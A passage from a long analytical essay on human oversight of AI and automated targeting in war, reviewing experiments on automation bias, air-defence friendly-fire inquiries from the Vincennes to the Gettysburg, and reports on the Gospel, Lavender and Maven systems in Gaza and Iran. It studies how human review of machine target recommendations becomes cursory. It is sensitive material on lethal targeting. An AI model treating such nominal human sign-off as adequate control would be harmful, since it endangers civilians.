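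For the same reason, "aversion" may be too strong a word. The reported result shows only that participants gave the machine less credit than the human, which is a fault only if the machine deserved at least as much.

The effect of civilian harm has two plausible explanations. An officer who may have to explain a strike that killed 15 people would probably rather rely on a human analyst, who can answer questions about it. A less flattering explanation is that the analyst can share the blame.

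More detail closed the gap, which seems like a success for "explainable AI", the effort to design systems that show the basis for their output. The abstract also reports that such features led to more thoughtful evaluations. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike. An officer needs that sort of information to ask a sensible question, such as how old an intercept is.

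But details can make a recommendation more persuasive without making it better. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow. Three pieces of data beside a wrongly identified house may make the identification look well supported. A useful follow-up would attach equally detailed explanations to good and bad targets and check whether participants became better at telling them apart.

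Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Its participants answered an experimental survey, while press reports from Gaza describe operators who approved real targets within seconds. The study and the reports don't necessarily conflict, since a survey can't reproduce the pressure of a real campaign.

He is also more worried that AI could lead to far more strikes by increasing the number of targets found, which the experiment didn't test. In his illustration, a human-led process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Even if officers were averse enough to the machine's recommendations to approve only half of them, while approving every target that people found, approved strikes would rise from 100 a year to more than 9,000.

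### Labels that made no difference

In the Australian experiment, 81 trainee officers had to decide whether to shoot someone they could see. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports the experiment, which ran in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

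The researchers filmed role players in two settings. In one, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and the labels could be right or wrong. Other clips had no boxes or labels. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the law of war and the Red Card's rules on opening fire.

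The labels had no statistically detectable effect on the trainees' decisions, which were not clearly better with correct labels than with wrong labels or none. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied mainly on what they could see for themselves. This result fits neither the hope that such software will prevent mistakes nor the fear that soldiers will simply follow it.

Trainees who relied on their own eyes did not do very well in the cabin clips, where the object in the person's hands had by far the largest effect. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logit, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, its coefficients imply that trainees watching the clearer footage were right about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the person carried a camera, meaning that they usually shot the person with the camera. An accurate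 label could have prevented this, but the trainees apparently made little use of it. In the clips of people walking past, they were right about 95 per cent of the time, so labels could not have helped much.

The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels. They had been told that labels could be wrong, which the researchers mention as a possible explanation. Across the full set of scenarios, wrong labels were as common as right ones, and a sensible gunner who noticed this would stop reading them. The result could therefore reflect calibrated trust in a bad system, and we can't infer from it how the same trainees would use software that was right 95% of the time.

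With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. For correct labels in the clearer cabin clips, the estimated effect is zero, but the margin of error includes a change from a 50 per cent chance of a correct decision to 40 or 60 per cent. A change of that size would affect many lives over thousands of decisions.

The trainees, in the gunner's position, could see the person and the object directly, but a commander who approves a strike on a building may see a roof, a name and a confidence score. The commander cannot use these to check whether the person inside is a fighter.

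### When people do follow the machine

This ability to check may explain why an experiment with a similar theme had nearly the opposite result. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) framed their task as a drone mission, though they did not set out to study soldiers, and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with an enemy or an allied symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

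In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In 62 per cent of those cases, their decision about whether to kill went against their first identification. Their first identifications were right 72 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed they were right only 54 per cent of the time. Those who deferred to the robot had been less confident at the start.

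The robot spoke after the evidence had disappeared, and participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. By contrast, the cadets in the easier aircraft rounds could check a guide, and the Australian trainees had video that looked live. This suggests that people defer most when they are unsure and can't look again. Holbrook and colleagues did not design their task to copy real targeting procedures, but in this respect it resembles a staff officer's position when software recommends a target from thousands of phone records that nobody has time to read.

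A run of good advice can have a similar effect, even on experts. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

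Radiologists who had read mammograms for years apparently came to trust the suggestions they were given after ten correct ones. Participants in the West Point and Australian experiments never saw such a run, because right and wrong advice arrived in random order. An army would presumably reject a targeting program that was wrong half the time, so officers in a working headquarters will be in a position more like the radiologists', and the first few hundred recommendations they receive may look fine.

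One military experiment did give participants a long time to get to know their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a hypothetical war. The options ranged from saving all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers, with about four million deaths.

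After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, about half of the cadets changed their choice (20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one). The adviser then made the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

This looks like considerable influence, and the robot had as much as the human. But no group of cadets answered the question again without advice, so some of the changes may have come from having a second chance to think. Changing one's mind also isn't necessarily a mistake, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. Tossell and colleagues do show that cadets don't reliably discount moral advice just because it comes from a machine. That fits poorly with the Israeli result, in which the human had the advantage precisely when many civilian lives were at stake.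 The cadets' long work with the robot may explain the difference, or the Israeli personnel may have had more reason to think about consequences.

### Tired, hurried and waiting for an alert

None of these studies puts people under anything like the pressure of an air defence crew. The aircraft task was timed, and participants in the nine-country study switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined less time with a worse picture, so either could explain the increase. No public experiment appears to have tested serving commanders on a realistic, timed stream of targets with planted errors.

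In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI-assisted pathology, time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe, because participants gave the AI's suggestions more weight when they were in a hurry. It didn't make the bias more frequent. If officers behave the same way, counting how often they follow bad advice would miss part of the harm caused by time pressure.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examines how people searched for underwater threats with the help of automatic cues. Fatigue did not change how much they used the cues, and their use was reasonably well calibrated, but they became more confident in their false alarms as they tired. A tired officer might rely on the software no more than usual and still see less reason to ask for a second sensor.

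The biggest gap is that neither experiment shows what officers would miss if the software raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission, because participants always had to identify an aircraft before the adviser said anything. The Australian trainees likewise watched a single person walk into view and knew that they had to make a decision. In a headquarters, nobody tells officers when there is something to decide.

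## What accident inquiries found about crews, training and automation

Air defence crews have worked for decades with systems that can identify and fire at an aircraft without waiting for a person. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators recover the recordings, question the people in the room and work out what the screens showed, sometimes to the second. Their reports describe how officers acted under real pressure, which the surveys and experiments could not do.

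### The airliner that seemed to be diving

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. About seven minutes after takeoff, the airliner was close enough to look like a threat, and the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

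The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and a review of it by Admiral William Crowe, then the country's most senior officer. In his review, Crowe explains how the crew came to mistake the airliner for a fighter.

The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". The sailor responsible for identification then queried its transponder, a device that answers radio signals with a code. His console showed a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters had been using, so he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Flight 655 never sent that code. The sailor had set his equipment to query the area around the airfield, and this setting didn't follow the aircraft automatically, so the reply may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the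 contact might be an airliner, but nobody else challenged the F-14 label.

The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Another sailor then reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after that report. The aircraft was actually climbing and had by then passed 13,000 feet. Three other people on watch also believed it was descending, and Fogarty never found a satisfactory explanation for the error.

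After an Iraqi jet hit another American ship, the USS Stark, in 1987, captains didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first under new rules of engagement. Flight 655 did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably. He thought that even the F-14 label had probably changed little, because Rogers would have had to treat an "assumed hostile" aircraft the same way.

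Crowe was not a neutral judge. Soon after the shooting, he had said publicly that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty found it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. The paper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators also faulted one officer for not adequately checking the information he passed to the captain. Central Command had censured an officer, but the defence secretary, on Crowe's advice, ordered it to withdraw the censure.

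Researchers often cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine that was right. In the CSET paper *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues repeat this and treat the shooting as an example of algorithm aversion.

Crowe's account only partly supports them. He wrote that the sensor data were accurate, but that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking and had never been advertised as able to. The crew therefore had no "civilian" label to reject. They misread or misreported the altitude, and they believed a transponder reply that may have come from another aircraft, which looks more like too much trust in the equipment than too little. Crowe also suggested that the ship's large display should show whether an aircraft is ascending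 or descending. The case is good evidence that stress and an awkward display can lead a crew into error, but it only weakly supports the claim that officers distrust machines.

### Crews who confirmed the wrong target

The U.S. Army's Patriot missile system itself made mistakes during the invasion of Iraq. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Another battery mistakenly tracked a third friendly jet, which bombed the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

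Patriot had wrongly classified the two lost aircraft as threats. It can fire by itself in automatic mode, but Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents it was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Those crews had a human in the loop who could have refused.

Their training helps to explain why. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". The Army noticed the crews' loss of skill, an ordinary technical deskilling, only after people had died. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed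 to keep track of everything else in the air.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It called the system a "substantial success" against missiles, but found that it had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. The equipment for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and crews could not combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors, so an operator who doubted how the system had labeled a target would have had little to check the label against.

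The panel also criticised decisions that no operator could have changed. The United States had deployed 40 batteries and its partners another 22. MIT Technology Review describes this as too many and attributes the excess to flawed intelligence about the Iraqi threat. The identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", and the panel, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, said it was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it properly.

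Most writers call the crews' behaviour automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) limits the term to cases where a person could realistically have used evidence against the machine's output. It includes the Patriot shootings because operators had noticed that some of the displays were wrong, but excludes errors made when the operator had an unreasonable workload or too little time to check.

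The label matters because the remedies differ. A lieutenant who ignores a contradiction on the screen needs better training. If the lieutenant has only a few seconds to decide and no second source of information, more training will achieve little. The Army would then do better to change the default mode or connect the battery to other radars. The public findings suggest that the Patriot crews had both problems.

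### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Patriot and Aegis have similar capabilities, so Kahn and colleagues can compare how the Army uses one and the Navy the other. They argue that the Army built its procedures with a bias towards trusting the system, and the Navy with a bias towards trusting the human.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft | By hand or automatically | By hand or automatically |
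| Firing without a human order | Possible; a person can stop it | Possible; a person can stop it |
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact |
| Training | Quick reactions and trust in the system | Equipment may fail; the people on watch are responsible |
| Fatal errors compared | Two friendly jets in 2003, three dead | One airliner in 1988, 290 dead |

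This is the most direct evidence available that professional norms shape human control. On paper, the two services had different habits, though these should have been similar if the machine alone determined how much people relied on it. The Army's crews behaved as one would expect from their doctrine and drills.

The comparison still rests on a few accidents 15 years apart. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shooting, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the shooting rather than what the crew had been taught. The Army guidance is stronger evidence because it came out the year before the crews in Iraq fired.

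The two services also had different jobs. Patriot crews were waiting for ballistic missiles, against which a fast automatic response makes sense. The Vincennes was dealing with gunboats, a helicopter under fire and an unknown aircraft, which someone had to interpret together. Perhaps naval officers would also have chosen automatic mode if they had been guarding a base against missiles. The Army may have erred by keeping habits suited to missiles when most of the objects in the sky were friendly aircraft.

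Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because investigators who know that a crew trusted a false label will look for the source of that trust and find it in the drills. Patriot crews also shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, presumably helped by the same drills, but no inquiry examined whether those crews had thought hard enough.

Guidance can also favor human decisions without favoring restraint in firing. The 1991 manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may not be working, and advises crews to send other aircraft to look. If there is no time and the correct reply doesn't come, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who followed that advice correctly could shoot down a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

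### The Gettysburg shoots down its own jet

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, a month after the CSET paper came out, an Aegis crew made almost exactly that mistake. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces had been attacking American ships from Yemen. The cruiser fired at two F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier. Both aircrew ejected from the first jet before the missile hit it. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

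The crew thought the jets were Houthi cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of what had gone wrong with the ship's picture of the sky:

- The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had failed, and the sailors on watch didn't know.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks.
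- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar aircraft overhead, which might have filled the gaps, was having radar trouble of its own.

Link 16 had also gone down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew had no reason to expect friendly aircraft. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the identification equipment and Link 16 were working.

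This resembles an error of omission. A working system would have marked the jets as friendly. A fault on the ship prevented this, and the crew mistook the missing mark for information about the aircraft.

The Gettysburg's crew had also had little practice with the people they were protecting. In the previous 45 days the ship had spent only seven with the carrier group, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. One official in the group complained that they had never had the chance to try something, find that it didn't work and try something else.

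The carrier group's lawyer seems to have been the first person in the group to notice a serious problem, after seeing friendly markings on a supposed missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to speak up and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

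People decided to fire, but automation contributed to the shooting. Navy officials told reporters that the identification fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting to correct flaws in Aegis. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" and a lack of cohesion, so someone who read only that summary would think the failure was purely human.

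The accident weakens the contrast between the Army and the Navy. Any preference the Navy had for human decisions did not make this crew suspicious of its identification equipment, even though the Navy had warned sailors about such equipment in 1991. Crews evidently need to practice a manual's norm regularly, or at least have someone on watch whose job is to ask whether the equipment is working.

In 1988 Crowe wrote that a captain in combat cannot double-check every report and must rely on his team. The Gettysburg's investigators judged its captain against the "totality of information" available to him, and criticised his team for not pushing back. The facts differ, since the Gettysburg had more ways to recognise its own side's jets. But officers learn from such verdicts what their profession will excuse, and a captain who read both would conclude that the Navy now expects him and his team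 to question more of what they are told.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

More friendly-fire incidents occurred in 2026, but public findings don't yet show whether automation contributed. On 2 March, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which made the incident sound similar to the Patriot shootings.

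Later reports said a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to Iranian drones may have fired all three missiles (AVweb, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*). US commanders had not confirmed this. In September the public still had no full explanation of why anyone had mistaken the jets for enemies (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*).

On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. This case should not count for or against automated air defence until investigators publish what the people who fired could see.

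### A few seconds of supervision

Bode and Tom Watts draw a much broader conclusion from the history of air defence. They studied the two fatal Patriot shootings and the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. In Bode's summary, decades of designing and using air defence weapons have made a very small human role seem normal.

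In the 1960s navies faced low-flying anti-ship missiles that seemed too fast for human crews, so engineers automated the detection and tracking of targets, and later part of their recognition. On the French Crotale, for example, the operator has only a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

Bode cites CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study of automation in the Patriot force, on how the operator changed from active controller to passive supervisor. At least 89 states now operate air defence systems of some kind.

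These weapons are arguably a special case. They protect a ship or a base, within a limited area, against threats that arrive in seconds, and without a quick automatic response a ship may be sunk. The United States exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review, which fits this reasoning.

That reply works well for a missile over open sea, but the accidents happened where friendly or civilian aircraft were also flying. By Crowe's account, air corridors cover more than half of the Persian Gulf, so a bounded area there is likely to contain airliners. Coalition jets were flying over the Patriot batteries, and the Gettysburg was next to a carrier recovering its own aircraft. Flight 655 was not especially fast. A policy that justifies automation by the speed of missiles should at least have a different setting for aircraft.

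Bode and Watts show convincingly how the operator's role shrank. Their evidence that the accepted standard fell is weaker, because they chose five cases that ended in disaster, and gunners shot down friendly aircraft long before automation. A stronger case would need doctrine or training records from before automation showing that armed forces expected more of crews then than they do now. It is also uncertain whether armed forces have come to accept a smaller role for operators of weapons that allow time to think.

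### The engagements that nobody examines

Inquiries are very good at showing how a mistake happened. The Vincennes inquiry, for example, revealed that the ship's transponder query stayed fixed on the airfield after the aircraft had left. But inquiries provide little evidence of how often crews trust a machine too much.

The clearest figure comes from a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, which puts friendly fire in Iraq at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements and calls that rate "unacceptable". This probably means two of eleven engagements were against friendly jets and the other nine were against missiles that Patriot may have shot down. One more mistake would have raised the rate to 25 per cent, and one fewer would have lowered it to 10 per cent. The figure also leaves out the times when a crew doubted a false label and held fire, and all the friendly aircraft that flew past safely.

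An inquiry into a single shooting, such as the one by the Vincennes, can't measure how much the crew relied on automation, because it can't test a second crew with a different display. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulator study that made such a comparison. Pilots using an automated checklist were instructed to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, and three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

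Armed forces could fill part of the gap by investigating near misses as thoroughly as losses. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 that night but did not fire at it. Investigators recorded this because the ship had just shot down another jet. If the crew had stopped before the first launch, the same failed equipment and false belief might have led to nothing more than a log entry.

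## Reports from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

Armed forces have published little about how their staffs approve targets in the current wars, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, and its quality varies. Official statements are on the record, but the officials usually have a policy to defend. Named witnesses risk their reputations. Anonymous witnesses can reveal secrets, but readers can't check what they saw or why they are talking. Some widely repeated claims are only inferences, for example from the number of targets a force hit in a day.

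### What the Gospel and Lavender do

Israel's military has used two main AI targeting systems in Gaza. One of them, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), identifies places to strike. According to a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, it uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media, and produces coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets. For example, it might detect a slight change in a field across several years of pictures, a sign that Hamas has buried a rocket launcher there. An analyst checks the suggestion, and a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the list of places and people the military may strike.

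Lavender finds people by giving each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, and so does frequently changing phone numbers or addresses. Many civilians also change these often in a war that has driven most of Gaza's population from their homes.

Israeli officials have publicized the scale of the software's use. Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as the army's chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. These statements are good evidence that the software mattered, but they don't show how carefully anyone checked its output.

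The public depends almost entirely on anonymous soldiers to learn how officers approve strikes on targets chosen by AI. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* recounts what six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine in 2024. Officers admitted spending about 20 seconds on approving a strike, although they knew that Lavender, the AI system that selected targets, picked the wrong person in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Many checked only that the target was a man. That check would miss most of the errors that matter, since a male teacher wrongly flagged because of his contacts would pass it.

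The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from either system took between three minutes and five hours. The two accounts may describe different steps, such as an analyst's review and an officer's final approval, or different weeks of the war. The twenty-second figure is therefore evidence of how some officers treated some targets, but a poor guide to the average vetting time.

Two people also told the Post that before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the requirement fell to one when the war began. Another soldier said that poorly trained troops in the division responsible for Gaza sometimes attacked people without any confirmation.

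In April 2024 the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and described its software as a tool that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It said its written directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful, and require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The military also said its tools had "minimised collateral damage".

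Part of this reply is compatible with the leaks, because an officer who looks at a target for 20 seconds has still approved it. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the accounts of the three people who described Lavender's scores to the Post. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the systems. It adds that even a tool that only collates intelligence can mislead an analyst who doesn't know how it does the collating.

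### Deference or orders

Some critics attribute the reported 20-second approvals to deference to the machine. Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, a lecturer at King's College London, told +972 that he was struck by how much autonomy the armed forces had given the technology and how reliable they considered it. Before the war, some Israeli intelligence leaders had worried that colleagues gave the software's predictions too much weight.

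Others think commanders caused the problem by deciding what counted as a good enough target and how many civilians a strike could kill. "Those are human decisions," Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the magazine. Noah Sylvia, who wrote the RUSI analysis, suspects a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue, but he blames any failure to distinguish militants from civilians "solely on human choices".

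The casualty allowances are the best evidence for the second view. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. In the present war the figure rose to about 15 for a low-level one, according to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony. RUSI cites allegations of more than 100 for a senior commander. American forces also used fixed limits in Iraq and Afghanistan, but these numbers are very high. An officer who approves a strike expecting 14 civilian deaths, under a limit of 15, is applying a limit his commanders set rather than deferring to a computer.

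The officers' knowledge of the error rate supports the same conclusion. In his original Lavender report in +972, Yuval Abraham wrote that the military approved wide use of the system after checking several hundred of its names by hand and finding about 90 per cent correct. The commanders had therefore measured its reliability and decided to accept about one mistake in ten. Whether they trusted it too much depends on what they expected officers to do about those mistakes. Officers could have caught many of them by checking a second independent source, but not by glancing at whether the target was male.

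One officer told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that speed, sixty targets take only 20 minutes, so workload alone doesn't explain the haste. He may have had other duties, or nobody may have expected him to look longer.

Deference may have mattered more at higher levels of command. A former senior official told the Post that reports for top commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, and doubted that even the people who wrote them always knew. A general may trust such a report, as generals have always trusted their staffs, without realizing that he is relying on a program.

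Another soldier described software for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were still in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower, then divided by the number who normally lived there. For example, 800 active phones in a district of 4,000 residents would give 20 per cent. The software showed a green light at 25 per cent or less, which was enough to send the building to a commander for a decision. The count missed people whose phone batteries were flat and children without phones. The commander still made the decision, but used a measure that could make a full building look nearly empty.

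The public evidence on Gaza fits an explanation based on orders better than one based on officers' bias, though nearly all of it comes from anonymous sources. If orders were the cause, teaching analysts about automation bias would have achieved little, because they would have needed the second source back and permission to take longer.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. In May, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

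Stanley gave these figures under his own name, but he was also promoting the system. In his statement, he raises the question of how to expand it from about 50,000 users to more than three million. He doesn't specify what takes seconds, and elsewhere in the statement he says that synchronising targeting across the region now takes hours instead of weeks. "Seconds" may therefore refer to a single step, such as putting a detected vehicle on a list of possible targets. In a video that ABC 17 News describes, Stanley showed Maven doing roughly that and passing the result into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider.

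According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but doesn't directly create targets. That is a more limited role than some accounts suggest. NOTUS, for example, relayed a report that Claude helped to "orchestrate" the first day's attacks.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, said in a recording that Democracy Now! broadcast, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He didn't say how many people made those decisions or how long they took.

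### Eighty-six seconds a strike

US forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person approving every strike would have had about 86 seconds for each, without sleeping. More approvers working in parallel would have had longer:

| Approvers on duty at once | Time for each strike |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 7 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
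| 42 | 1 hour |

Giving each of 1,000 strikes in a day an hour of an officer's attention would take 84 officers working 12-hour shifts. A force that can launch that many strikes can surely find 84 officers, so the number of strikes doesn't by itself rule out careful judgment. How much judgment is possible depends on how many officers commanders assign to the work.

It is harder to add people with the authority to approve strikes than to add analysts. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 strikes were likely to kill civilians and that the rules required one general to decide on each of those. In 24 hours without sleep, the general would have about seven minutes per strike. More analysts would improve the briefings but wouldn't give the general more time.

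The 86-second figure does not describe what actually happened. Planners had probably approved many of the first day's targets before the war, since fixed sites such as naval bases don't move. Accounts also differ on whether the 1,000 were "attacks" or "targets", and one target can require several attacks.

The same calculation for Gaza gives about one target every three minutes, based on 12,000 targets between 7 October and 2 November 2023. According to the Post, some 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock in the early days. If 100 of them were on duty at a time, they had about five hours of staff time for each target. Many did other work, and they also had to check suggestions that never led to a strike. But even if only a tenth of that time went on vetting, each target would have had half an hour. Twenty-second approvals probably resulted from how the military divided the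 work and what it asked people to check.

Software could still produce target packages faster than any plausible staff could review them. The online encyclopedia article *2026 Minab school attack* puts Maven's capacity at 1,000 target packages an hour. The figure is poorly sourced, but at that rate 20 approvers would have 72 seconds for each package. Software would have to set the order of review, which is the triage trap in practice.

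### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and the pharmacy next door. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances and a painted sports field were added. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data, supplied to CENTCOM, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers reportedly took coordinates from that data without checking them against recent pictures.

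According to CNN's anonymous sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed alerts in important databases warning that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets at the start of the war.

If the sources are right, the failure was almost the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode a correct warning in their own system. The officials who spoke to the New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. The Pentagon benefits from that view because it wants to expand Maven, but the view fits the rest of the evidence.

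Software may have contributed indirectly, because a staff that can assemble targets much faster has to recheck old data faster too, or strike without rechecking it. A few minutes of searching would probably have revealed the school, which had been online for years and whose new layout was visible in public satellite pictures. The crew that launched the missiles, much like the pilot in Ekelhof's night bombing mission, had little chance of knowing any of this, so the failure of control lay with the people who maintained and approved the data.

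An investigating officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April. By early July the Pentagon still hadn't released them or ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. CNN's sources said that CENTCOM had meanwhile let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews. If so, other commanders still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from them.

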